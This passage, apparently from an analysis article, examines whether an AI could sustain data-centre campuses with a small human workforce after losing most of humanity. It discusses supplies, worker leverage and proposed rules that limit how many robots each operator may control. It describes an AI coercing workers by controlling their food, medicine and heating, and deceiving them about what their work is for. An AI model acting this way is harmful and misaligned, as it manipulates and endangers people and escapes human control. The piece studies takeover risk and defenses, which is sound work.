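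The workers would also have to be in the right place. A fab engineer in Taiwan is no use to a power plant in Texas, and the planes and ships that could move people need crews too. Robots would also have to be where the work is. Chinese companies made more than 97 percent of the humanoids shipped in early 2026, according to TechNode, while the reference campus is modeled on one in Texas.

Supplies would be the most urgent problem, because the reduced crews in past emergencies all relied on deliveries from outside. Gas would run short within days of a sudden collapse, and the grid might fail even with every operator at work, because most electricity demand would disappear. An isolated campus with its own wells, power plant and stored food might get through this, but today's campuses almost certainly wouldn't, because they depend on suppliers all over the world.

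If the population instead declined slowly, over several decades, an AI could move industries closer together, train successors, let unneeded factories close and correct mistakes as they appeared. That makes the small-workforce numbers much more realistic, but it would also give people time to notice and resist.

Survivors would also have to be willing to work, and many would have just lost their families. The closest real case is the occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, where posting soldiers at the gate did not produce a full crew, even though some of those who stayed may have had no objection to working there.

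### What a small workforce could demand

As Cotra points out, a group of thousands or hundreds would be easier to coerce or recruit. But a small group can also agree more easily to stop work, and each member is harder to replace. ExxonMobil could bring in contractors when it locked out its refinery workers, but an AI that had lost the rest of humanity would have no contractors to bring in.

Workers' leverage depends on how soon their absence would cause problems and whether the AI can replace them. Control-room operators could stop a power plant within hours, but software could take over most of their work. Fab engineers are extremely hard to replace, but a campus with spare chips might run for years without them. Electricians and mechanics probably have the most leverage, because stopped chillers need repair sooner than novices could learn the trade.

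An AI could weaken this position by controlling the workers' food, medicine and heating. Each side could then ruin the other, but the workers would probably give in first if the AI had a second campus with another crew. The AI might also hide what the work was for, since workers who don't know they are helping an AI against other people have no reason to bargain. A reader of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, pointed out that people in an Amazon warehouse already follow a computer's instructions on what to pick and pack.

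Lee would prefer to prevent AI from controlling weapons and key infrastructure. One of his readers suggested a rule that only operators on site may control repair robots, with each operator controlling at most ten. A million robots would then need 100,000 operators on every shift, far more than Cotra's thousands. Another reader objected that somebody would break the rule for profit, and that a secret wireless link is hard to detect. The second reader preferred to ban robots with human-level dexterity, which are easier to recognize, and accepted that the economic cost would be huge.
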